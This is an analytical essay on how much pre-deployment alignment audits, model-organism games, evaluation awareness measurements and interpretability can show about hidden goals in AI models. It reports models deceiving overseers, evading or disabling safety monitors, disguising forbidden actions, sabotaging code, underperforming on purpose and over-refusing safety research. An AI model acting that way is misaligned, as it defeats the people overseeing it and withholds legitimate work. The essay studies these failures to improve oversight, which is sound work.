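Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 models (5%) have hidden goals and that audits raise no false alarms. Both assumptions are invented for illustration. An audit with a 90% detection rate catches 45 of the 50 and passes the other five, along with the 950 models that have no hidden goals. The chance that a model which passed has hidden goals is 5 in 955, or 0.5%. With a detection rate of 50%, it is 25 in 975, or 2.6%, and with 20% it is 40 in 990, or 4.0%. A clean audit therefore raises confidence that a model has no hidden goals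 from 95% to 99.5%, 97.4% or 96.0%, depending on the detection rate.

The prior matters as much as the detection rate. Every number in this table is invented or follows from invented ones:

| Prior | After a clean audit that catches 90% | That catches 50% | That catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 25% | 3.2% | 14.3% | 21.1% |

Someone who initially sees a 1% chance that a system is misaligned and distrusts the audit ends up about as confident in the system as someone who starts at 5% and trusts the audit.

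False alarms make a clean result weaker evidence of alignment, because fewer aligned models pass the audit. If the audit catches half of the misaligned models but also flags a fifth of the aligned ones, a clean result lowers the 5% prior probability of misalignment only to 3.2%. If it flags both kinds equally often, a clean result doesn't change the probability.

### Where the prior comes from

Anthropic argues for a low prior probability of misalignment but gives no figure. One reason is that its earlier models have a clean record in heavy use, which suggests that a similar development process will produce a similar result.

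A track record of earlier models without hidden goals can't by itself support a very low prior that the next model has them, because there haven't been many models. Suppose a company had released ten models (an invented number), all without hidden goals. If it knew nothing else and treated every rate of hidden goals as equally plausible beforehand, as Littlewood and Strigini did with software failure rates, the eleventh model would have a one in twelve chance, or about 8%, of having hidden goals. The company also can't directly observe that the first ten had no hidden goals, and has to infer it from their clean records.

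Anthropic gives the continuity argument less weight for Mythos Preview because of its jump in capability, but thinks the parts of the model's development that matter most for alignment were similar enough to give some evidence. It also names two ways continuity could fail. Somebody could corrupt the training data, which might change a model's goals sharply from one version to the next. Or a coherently misaligned model could decide that it must not be caught and do nothing noticeable for many months. Anthropic considers the second very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, because it would have expected to see less skilful failures first.

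Anthropic has also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to its normal training process did not readily lead to coherent or subtle misalignment, which suggests that such misalignment doesn't easily arise by accident. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists this difficulty as a reason for its prior expectations. But the experiments used versions of Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says this significantly limits its confidence that the finding applies to Mythos Preview. By August 2026 the company had become less sure of this evidence, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

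Anthropic's other main reason for confidence is that, before training, it checks the training environments, the simulated tasks in which the model earns rewards. It looks for reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task. It also searched separately for environments in which gaining power or resources would help the model score well, and found none that were concerning. In the search for reward hacks, Anthropic found and fixed many problems but missed some, and it has not measured what share it catches.

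During training, automated monitors read what the model does. Anthropic tested a key part of this monitoring on realistic reward hacks and found that it caught about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. It also reliably detected several datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. It missed some hacks in which a model does only the part of the task that will be graded. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite detectable hacks to make them less obvious. None fell below the threshold for a severe issue when Mythos Preview had one attempt at each, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic regards the 50-attempt test as unrealistically hard, since it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

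Some kinds of misalignment would not show up in this data. A model may pick up bad behaviour from the text it first learns from, and later training may fail to remove it. Anthropic believes this is why Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. A model can also draw the wrong lesson from examples that are each harmless. Anthropic expects both kinds to be patchy and poorly hidden, and therefore less severe, at least at current levels of capability. A model that was already deceiving its trainers could also produce innocent-looking data.

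Mythos Preview's recklessness shows the limits of the training checks. The monitors had picked up some loosely similar reward hacking during training, but Anthropic couldn't tell how it would carry over to real work, and when staff began using the model, the company didn't know how risky it was. Anthropic now attributes the recklessness mainly to accidental misgeneralisation, which it wouldn't expect to see directly in training. It rates the protection from its whole training process as "moderately strong".

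Both grounds, like the audit itself, also depend on misaligned models revealing their misalignment. If that assumption is wrong, the prior should be higher and the detection rate lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts the prior probability of misalignment at 2% and the detection rate at 90%, assuming the model is bad at hiding misalignment. A clean audit lowers the probability to 0.2%. If the model is good at hiding misalignment, and the right figures are 10% and 20%, the same clean audit lowers the probability only to 8.2%. Changing only one of the two figures would understate how much the result depends on the assumption.

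### What informed people believe

Outside opinion could in principle supply a prior for whether a system is aligned, but most published probabilities are about how badly AI could turn out for the world. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* collected views in early 2026. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, has written that the existential risk from misalignment could come down to 7% with enough political will and investment in safety.

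These figures cover many future systems and include what people do with them. Someone could give extinction a 25% chance and still think it very unlikely that this year's model has hidden goals. Someone could also think the model probably has hidden goals but that extinction is very unlikely, if they believe such goals are common but mostly harmless.

The reasons behind the figures are more useful for setting a prior. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that models learn human values fairly well from human text, and that developers can learn from many failed attempts at alignment because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist, doubts developers will have enough time to learn this way. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, believes in improving safeguards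 step by step but says developers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't yet superhuman. Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's, also expect the hard part to come with systems that are smarter than people. On this view, a developer can hold a low prior for today's models and a much higher one for their successors, and has to keep revising it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses something close to the prior, meaning how likely misalignment is before an assessment is taken into account. He doubts many of Anthropic's arguments but accepts that its current models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, since people would probably have noticed it. He is much less reassured about misalignment that depends on context.

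### Which kind of misalignment an audit can find

Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous than the context-dependent kind. A model that has unwanted goals in nearly every context will probably have them when a rare chance to do great damage comes up. It could also take many small steps that add up, or prepare something in one session and finish it in another. Such goals would have been active during training, which would have penalized open signs of them, so if any survived, the model is more likely to pursue them carefully and covertly.

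Coherent misalignment should be easier to find because the unwanted goals come into play in most situations. Almost any test then gives the model a chance to reveal them in its written reasoning or to misbehave when tempted. This argument holds only while models are bad at hiding their goals. It also doesn't apply to misalignment that appears only in narrow contexts, so Anthropic treats its audit mainly as evidence about coherent misalignment.

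A single detection rate doesn't show this difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 models in 1,000 are coherently misaligned and the audit catches 90% of them, while 30 have context-dependent misalignment and it catches 20%. Two of the first group pass, along with 24 of the second and the 950 models with neither problem. The chance that a model that passed is coherently misaligned has fallen from 2% to 0.2%, but the chance that it has context-dependent misalignment has fallen only from 3% to 2.5%. Coherent misalignment's share of the misaligned models drops from two fifths before the audit to about a thirteenth among those that pass.

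thezvi argues that context-dependent misalignment could be as dangerous as coherent misalignment, because the context could be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or its having enough power to gain a lot by misbehaving. Anthropic expects the contexts that trigger misalignment to coincide only rarely with good opportunities to misbehave, but it concedes that they could, and that an apparent opportunity may itself be the trigger.

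### Measuring the detection rate with planted behaviours

Researchers can't calculate a detection rate from real models alone, because they don't know how many hidden goals the audits have missed. They instead build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to be misaligned. In an auditing game, investigators try to find the planted misalignment without being told what it is.

In an early auditing game in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this under questioning. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective. Anthropic says the game is its only major exercise in which the trainers worked hard to make the trait difficult to discover. All four teams examined the same model, so the result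 is better evidence of how much investigators vary than of how many kinds of misalignment they would catch.

Anthropic then replaced the human investigators with AI agents. One of these automated audits found seven of ten quirks planted through written instructions. VentureBeat reported that the agents struggled with subtle quirks, such as self-promotion and holding back on research, and with quirks that were hard to trigger, such as writing code that cheats on specific tests.

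A third exercise used four variants of Claude Sonnet 4 that had become misaligned through reward hacking. Anthropic had trained them with a realistic version of its own production process, so their misalignment is closer to the kind that could arise by accident than that of most model organisms. The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than normal comparison models. A short manual review found deception in all four that was serious enough to prompt a major investigation. It also found concerning behaviour in the comparison models, though less of it. Having normal models for comparison made the auditors' task easier than assessing a new model, because a developer has no version of a new model that is known to be free of the problem.

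Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also tested for false alarms by including innocent models in their game (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. They trained three copies to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and kept two models as benign comparisons. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

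Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The automated auditor alone would have identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had found incriminating transcripts from the other two and had usually scored them correctly, but averaging hid those scores, and the summary report omitted the evidence. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. One saboteur had been asked to fix a crashing safety monitor and had switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour.

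The game was harder than a real audit because even the benign models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs stand out less. But it was also much easier in another way, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The researchers conclude only that the audit would catch a model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

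In Anthropic's most recent exercise, as of April 2026, the audit missed that the model was putting bugs into code, but monitoring caught it. The researchers had chosen a behaviour that would be hard for an audit to find, but they hadn't trained the model to hide it. Every earlier exercise had counted as a success.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a less encouraging result from a game in which investigators tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Talking to the models, without seeing inside them, was not enough to identify the underperforming ones.

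### A larger set of model organisms

Most of these exercises used a handful of models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, all from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising work only when it comes from Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on conversations that show it, and in others by training on documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, some with only examples of evasive answers and others with penalties for confessing as well.

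The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. These were some of the results:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
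| A helper that has the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, the public audit tool | 30.9% |
| A way of pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Several tools made the agent perform worse. With the Petri reports, it asked fewer questions of its own and pursued ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Models that had been pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. Even when a tool turned up the right evidence, the agent could misinterpret it. Reports on one model described it growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

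The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and received the gentler training against confessing, and 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training. On the second kind, no tool raised the rate by more than about two points over ordinary chat. A clean result would lower the invented 5% prior to 2.5% in the first case and 3.9% in the second. A developer who tested its audit only on the first kind of model would overestimate how well it works.

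These rates don't transfer directly to a company's audit. A more capable investigator, or a human reading the transcripts, would probably do better. But the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment also can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### How little a few exercises establish

The total number of successes across all these games would have no clear meaning, because the games used different models, behaviours and investigators. Most of the individual games are too small to give a precise detection rate. Seven successes out of ten, for example, gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 93%. A clean result would lower the 5% prior to 3.3% if the detection rate were 35%, and to 0.4% if it were 93%.

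Even a perfect score is weak evidence when an audit has been tested on only a few models. An auditor who catches 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty. The evidence on false alarms is weaker still, since an auditor who wrongly accuses 78% of innocent models would clear two out of two also about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 90% of some kind of misalignment, a developer would have to catch 29 out of 29 different model organisms of that kind. For a clean audit to lower the probability of misalignment from 5% to 0.1%, the audit would need a detection rate of about 98%, and showing that would take roughly 150 successes in a row.

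AuditBench has many runs, but 16 runs on one model don't count as tests of 16 kinds of misalignment. It covers 14 behaviours, and its main results come from one base model.

### From planted to natural misalignment

Testing more model organisms would narrow these ranges, but it would still only measure how often assessments detect misalignment that researchers planted. Misalignment that arises by accident could be easier or harder to detect.

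Real misalignment may be harder to find than behaviours that researchers plant through narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training changes a small part of a model's internal workings in ways that people can read. Goals that developed gradually over a whole training process might be more spread out. Researchers also choose behaviours that they can describe in a sentence, because they need to be able to say whether an investigator found them. Real misalignment may have no such description, and in a real audit nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

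But planted misalignment can also be unusually hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models against confessing because many had admitted to the behaviour when asked. A model whose misalignment arose by accident may have had no such training. Some natural failures are easy to see. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents, though nobody had trained them to do so.

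Experience with real audits suggests that alignment assessments miss some misbehaviour. METR (2026) mostly agreed with Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, but disagreed most about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR pointed to several minor kinds of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed and suspected there were others. In a separate study, Anthropic calls evaluations such as Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

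Misses like these could help a developer estimate the detection rate for natural misalignment. The developer would list the kinds of misbehaviour that users and monitors discovered after release, then check how many the audit had already found. If the audit had found 12 of the 20 kinds listed (invented figures), the estimate would be 60%. This works only if the audit and later use are about equally good at revealing each kind. A goal that a model hides from both would never be listed, so the estimate would be too high for the misalignment that developers worry about most.

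### The argument for many imperfect tests

Bowman argues in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* that developers can get by without a precise detection rate. He doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will work. He therefore proposes that developers test a model in many largely independent ways and, when a test shows a problem, look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Monitoring after release provides further chances to catch what the tests missed.

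The plan depends on the claim that detection is tractable. Bowman argues that if an early system with roughly human abilities were misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal it in time. He doesn't think any single method is reliable enough, but to evade half a dozen of them, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its readable internal workings, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from a great many fake ones. He adds that researchers had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers wouldn't have seen the cases that nobody caught.

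Passing several tests is much stronger evidence of alignment if the tests fail independently. Suppose each of six tests catches half of all misaligned models (an invented rate), and whether one test misses a model doesn't affect the chance that the others will. Only one misaligned model in 64 passes all six, so a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from the 5% prior to 0.08%. Suppose instead that one misaligned model in ten can evade every test, while the tests work as before on the rest. The probability then falls only to 0.6%, and adding more tests of the same kind would barely lower it further.

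Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence that auditing tools have different blind spots, as Bowman's plan requires, and some that they fail together. Their agent recognised models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with the Petri reports, compared with 17 with ordinary chat, but it did much worse with the reports than with chat on models that care strongly about animal welfare. On the models that were hardest to audit, however, nine of the 12 tools scored below ordinary chat and the other three barely helped, so the tools' failures there largely coincided.

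thezvi questions whether developers would notice the warning signs at all. Replying to Anthropic's claim in August 2026 that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, he points to the hacking tests that the company had accidentally left connected to the internet. Models had unintended access in 141,006 runs, and Anthropic found the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. The records did contain the evidence, which supports Bowman's view that detection is possible, but a test protects nobody until someone looks at the result.

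Repeated testing also selects for models that pass, as Anthropic's essay points out. If a developer retrains a model every time it fails a test, the version that finally passes may be aligned or just better at evading the tests. Bowman thinks a developer with a full set of excellent tests might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, while one with two or three could go wrong after a handful of cycles.

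The earlier failures should also change the prior. If the tests have caught four versions in a row, a 5% prior that the fifth has hidden goals is hard to defend. With an illustrative prior of 50%, a clean result from an audit that catches 90% of models with hidden goals still leaves a 9% chance that this one has them, even if retraining has not made the model better at evading the audit.

Bowman recommends that researchers who know all the tests try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the developer learns which test to improve. If they fail, he regards this as only indirect evidence of safety, because there are far more possible misaligned models than anyone could build. His argument covers only systems of about human ability. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways around the tests that no human would have thought to try. Bowman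 hopes that by then developers can give much of the safety research to earlier AI systems, which would have passed the same kinds of test.

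## Why good behaviour in tests may not carry over to use

Failure rates and detection rates from tests are useful only if a model behaves much the same way in real work. A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Its training may also have raised its test scores without changing what it does elsewhere.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. To count stated awareness, a developer has a judge model mark the answers and written reasoning that mention a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that the rate of stated awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one large run of reinforcement learning.

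*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) discusses a broader habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about rewards, graders or oversight that are not part of the scenario itself. This can happen in training, in a test or in real use. OpenAI found that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during training to improve their capabilities. A model can therefore learn to think about graders from ordinary coding or mathematics tasks.

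A model's awareness that it is being tested is harder to measure when the model doesn't state it. To look for this in Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed the scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. It then used an activation verbalizer, a tool that turns a model's activations into short plain-language descriptions. Anthropic applied it where the model's turn begins, because models often store information about the coming answer there. A judge then looked for descriptions such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

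In the remaining audit sessions, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, most of it unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports a much higher figure, saying that the model silently suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. That figure apparently comes from a count of conversations, and one audit session may contain dozens of them. Anthropic found no unstated awareness in 71.3% of conversations, which leaves 28.7%. The share is more than half when whole sessions are counted, though some sessions end with a "debrief" that talks openly about testing. The share therefore depends on whether turns, conversations or sessions are counted, just as the rate of cover-ups depends on whether completions or tasks are counted.

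Figures for other models also count different things. Forkast reports that those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the table come from Apollo Research's tests. The range for six OpenAI models comes from a study of coding agents that Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises. The figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from cheema. Google does not appear to have published a comparable rate.

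| Model | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a version saved during training | Samples that state a suspicion of an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples that state a suspicion of an alignment test | 16% |
| Six OpenAI models | Attempts at a coding-agent test that state a suspicion | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Audit conversations with unstated awareness | 28.7% |
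| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which a suspicion shaped a choice | 43% |

The drop from 43% to 16% could mean that Sol recognises fewer tests, or that it writes down fewer of its suspicions. Counting stated awareness can't show which is true, and would have missed most of the awareness Anthropic found in Mythos Preview.

### Worse in the test than in use

There was evidence in 2025 that models behave better when they suspect a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being in a test led the models to take more covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, and adding such remarks led them to take fewer. The same researchers had trained o3 to be more honest, which cut its covert actions from 13% to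 0.4%. The training also made the model mention tests more explicitly, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that greater awareness of being tested may have distorted the results.

A later OpenAI study found the opposite, with models behaving worse in a test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) gave six models long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. They compared the results with similar decisions in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did the right thing less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae.

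The models stated that they were in a test at least 57.0% of the time when they were in one, compared with between 4.6% and 23.5% of the time in real use. But awareness alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agents only that they were in a test, performance didn't change significantly. Telling them what the test was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

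The models' guesses about the test's purpose fit this pattern. Agents that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 46.1% overall. Those that thought it was about resisting prompt injection succeeded in only 22.8%. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or a file, so an agent that mistakes a genuine warning for an attack has a reason to ignore it. The gap between test and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

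The comparison of guesses is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent that reads a warning carefully may be more likely both to guess the purpose and to obey the warning. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately, and if the test cases were harder, that could explain part of the gap. Hsu and Arnesen caution that six models are too few for broad conclusions.

The results from 2025 and 2026 are compatible if a model's guess about the purpose of a test affects its behaviour more than the bare fact of being tested. A model that suspects a test of honesty can easily work out what a good answer looks like. In the coding test, the right action was easier to misjudge. A simple formula shows how the direction of the error can change:

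$$\text{test} - \text{use} = a\,\big[\,g\,(r_{+} - r_0) - (1-g)\,(r_0 - r_{-})\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is the share of test cases in which the model recognises the test, and $g$ is the share of those cases in which it correctly guesses the test's purpose. The model's success rate is $r_0$ when it does not recognise the test, $r_{+}$ after a correct guess and $r_{-}$ after a wrong one. The formula assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test.

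Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds 70% of the time in ordinary use and in tests it doesn't recognise. When it recognises a test, it succeeds 90% of the time if it guesses the test's purpose correctly and 30% of the time if it guesses wrongly. Suppose also that it recognises the test in 60% of cases. If 90% of its guesses are correct, the test overstates its success in ordinary use by 8.4 percentage points. If half are correct, the test understates it by 6 points, and if two-thirds are correct, the errors cancel out. A developer who knows only how often the model recognises the test therefore can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

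The direction of the error in a test score is easier to predict for a model that is deliberately hiding unwanted goals. Such a model would try to do well in any alignment test it recognised, so its score would overstate its alignment. The finding that ordinary coding agents misread a test and did worse should therefore do little to reassure a developer worried about concealment.

### Comparing models and estimating a rate

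OpenAI reports that models with better scores on the test still tended to behave better in production. The test was therefore of some use for ranking models, even though its scores were inaccurate measures of how often they respect warnings. For example, a test that scored every model 20 points too low would still rank them correctly.

However, the gaps differed by up to 27 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two models with close test scores. Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, score 60% and 50% on the test. If A's gap is 12 points and B's is 35, A succeeds 72% of the time in real use and B succeeds 85% of the time. Six models are also a small sample for judging a ranking. Even if test scores were unrelated to performance in real use, a sample of six would show a rank correlation of about 0.8 or more one time in twenty.

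Estimating an absolute rate is harder. If a model succeeded in 50% of test cases (an invented figure), adding the smallest and largest gaps from the study would give a success rate in use between 60.2% and 87.4%. Its failure rate could be anywhere from 12.6% to 39.8%, a threefold range. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly, which should help it correct such estimates. The correction will work for a new model only if that model's gap is similar to those of earlier ones.

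More capable models are better at spotting odd tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look planted. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. This makes it harder to compare successive versions of a model, which is otherwise the best use for a fixed set of tests. A higher score could mean that the new version behaves better, or that it is better at guessing what the test is for. Replaying real conversations reduces the problem. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use.

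### Training towards the measure

A test can also lose its value even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In its April 2026 report, Anthropic uses the term "Goodharting" for cases where a model learns to do well on a particular alignment test in a way that doesn't carry over to similar situations.

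The simplest cause is contamination, in which the test ends up in the training data. Repeatedly adjusting the training based on test scores can have a similar effect, even if the test stays out of that data. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good changes to the training, measures each with a random error of 1 point (invented figures), and keeps the one that scores highest. Its score will be about 1.5 points too high, just by luck. That advantage should disappear on a different test that played no part in the choice. This is the main reason for held-out tests, which developers keep away from training and from decisions about it.

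Anthropic keeps public test sets out of its training data with canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that mark a document for exclusion. It also says it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment tests for training and does not train its models directly against its audits or monitors.

Training may also make a model's written reasoning less useful for spotting misbehaviour if graders can see that reasoning. A technical error let graders see some of Mythos Preview's reasoning during training on computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so comparing Mythos Preview with those models might not reveal whether it made the reasoning less useful. Anthropic had also filtered some of its training transcripts with tools that could read the reasoning.

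When an audit or monitor does find a problem, Anthropic keeps three sets of data separate:

1. The audits and monitoring that found the problem stay out of training, and Anthropic does not tune its fixes against them.
2. Researchers build a simple, fixed test that recreates the problem, and try out fixes on that.
3. The training examples for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither.

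For example, one model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance in the model's safety training data, which had taught it to refuse requests written in a certain style. Anthropic corrected the imbalance without training on any AI safety research requests, so a fall in refusals of those requests is better evidence that the underlying problem has gone.

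Anthropic addressed the recklessness of early versions of Mythos Preview in a similar way, by adding training environments that penalised actions such as destructive workarounds and giving oneself extra permissions. These environments didn't reward finishing the task, because such a reward could have taught the model to do the same things less visibly. Anthropic didn't try to reproduce the complex internal work in which the worst behaviour had appeared, so any later improvement there must come from generalisation. Anthropic concludes that the risk of Goodharting in its alignment tests is low.

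These precautions make overfitting less likely but can't rule it out. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits influence training indirectly, because it acts on what they find. Each time it does, the audit becomes slightly less independent of the model. A model may also recognise a test that was held out of training, since a scenario it has never seen can still look like a test.

Training can teach a model to try to satisfy graders in general. Anthropic's system card describes a training task in which Mythos Preview had to work without macros, which are small programs inside a document. The model used macros anyway and set an unused variable called "No_macro_used" to true. It wrote nothing about a grader, but the activation verbalizer described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about a grader caused the behaviour.

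### Suppressing the signal for "this is a test"

If researchers can find the internal signal for "this is a test", they can weaken it and see whether the model behaves differently. This is a form of steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. Anthropic used steering on an early version of Mythos Preview.

1. An automated process wrote pairs of prompts that were similar except for one idea. For example, an agent recognised that it was in a test in one prompt and not in the other.
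2. Researchers recorded the model's activations on both kinds of prompt and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a vector $v$ that roughly represents the idea.
3. They ran the automated audit again and subtracted a small multiple of the vector from the activations $h$ at every layer:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

4. They compared the results with an ordinary audit, and with audits in which they had subtracted unrelated vectors, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

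Anthropic made one such vector for recognising tests, one for sensitivity to monitoring and one for behaving differently when observed. It set $\alpha$ to about the highest value that didn't make the model's output strange.

When any of the three was suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. It became more likely to help people with misuse, which was the largest increase. Following harmful standing instructions and deceiving users increased less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

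The increase suggests that the unsteered audit made the model look somewhat better than it was. But harmful requests are common in tests, so the vector for "this is a test" may partly represent "this request is suspicious". Subtracting it could then make the model less cautious about misuse in general, including in real use. The comparison with unrelated vectors shows that the increase isn't just due to disturbing the model, but it doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

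The small effect on deception and power-seeking is harder to interpret, because the model may have had no such behaviour to reveal or may still have recognised the tests after steering. Anthropic concedes it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. It cites a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues as some support for the method in general, but says nobody has shown that it works in Anthropic's own settings. Researchers could check this directly by training a model to misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test, then measuring how often steering brings out the misbehaviour. Without that rate, nobody can say how much finding no misbehaviour under steering should raise confidence in a model.

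### Reading a model's internals

Steering is one use of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Another is to help show whether a harmful act was deliberate. In one task, an early version of Mythos Preview had to search a database without reading certain records, but its search was too broad and showed it the answer. Anthropic looked at the model's features, patterns of activation that researchers have linked to particular ideas. None of the worrying features was active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model gave a deliberately vague estimate to hide what it knew.

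Much of this was already visible in the written reasoning, which included the aim of making the estimate look "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence added more in another case, in which an early version gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and made its code disable itself afterwards. The model's comment in the code explained this innocently, as a way to keep later file comparisons clean, but the verbalizer described it as "cleanup to avoid detection".

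The error rate of such readings is hard to determine, and the closest thing to an estimate comes from a check on the verbalizer's findings about evaluation awareness. Anthropic applied the method to 465 transcripts of real work in Claude Code, which contained about 2,700 turns by the model. The method found unstated awareness in seven turns, or roughly 0.3%. None of this work was a test, so 0.3% is how often the method reports awareness of a test when there is none. If the rate were the same in the audits, only about one in thirty of the turns that showed awareness there would be a false alarm.

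However, Anthropic says the false-alarm rate may be higher in high-stakes situations, which are common in its audits and rare in everyday coding. In some of the seven turns, the model may also have actually suspected a test and been mistaken. The check also doesn't show how often the method misses awareness, because nobody has a set of transcripts in which a model is known to have silently recognised a test.

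Different tools can also give conflicting results. Anthropic built a second detector for evaluation awareness from pairs of prompts, and found that it was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. In another training task, Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify any. The verbalizer found signs of reasoning about a grader in about a tenth of the text, while the features showed none. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspects that its set of features was too small. That may be right, but Anthropic made this judgement without independent evidence of what the model was representing.

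Even a correct reading of a feature may not predict what the model will do. In one case, Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it shouldn't have used. When researchers weakened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model went about the task by ordinary means. When they moderately strengthened the same feature, the search also became less common, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misconduct more common. The feature seems to represent both the idea of a forbidden act and the sense that it is wrong, so a developer who finds it active can't tell from that whether the model will go ahead or refuse. The effects of individual features also often changed during training, so a reading checked on one version of a model may mean something else in the next.

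### Watching real use

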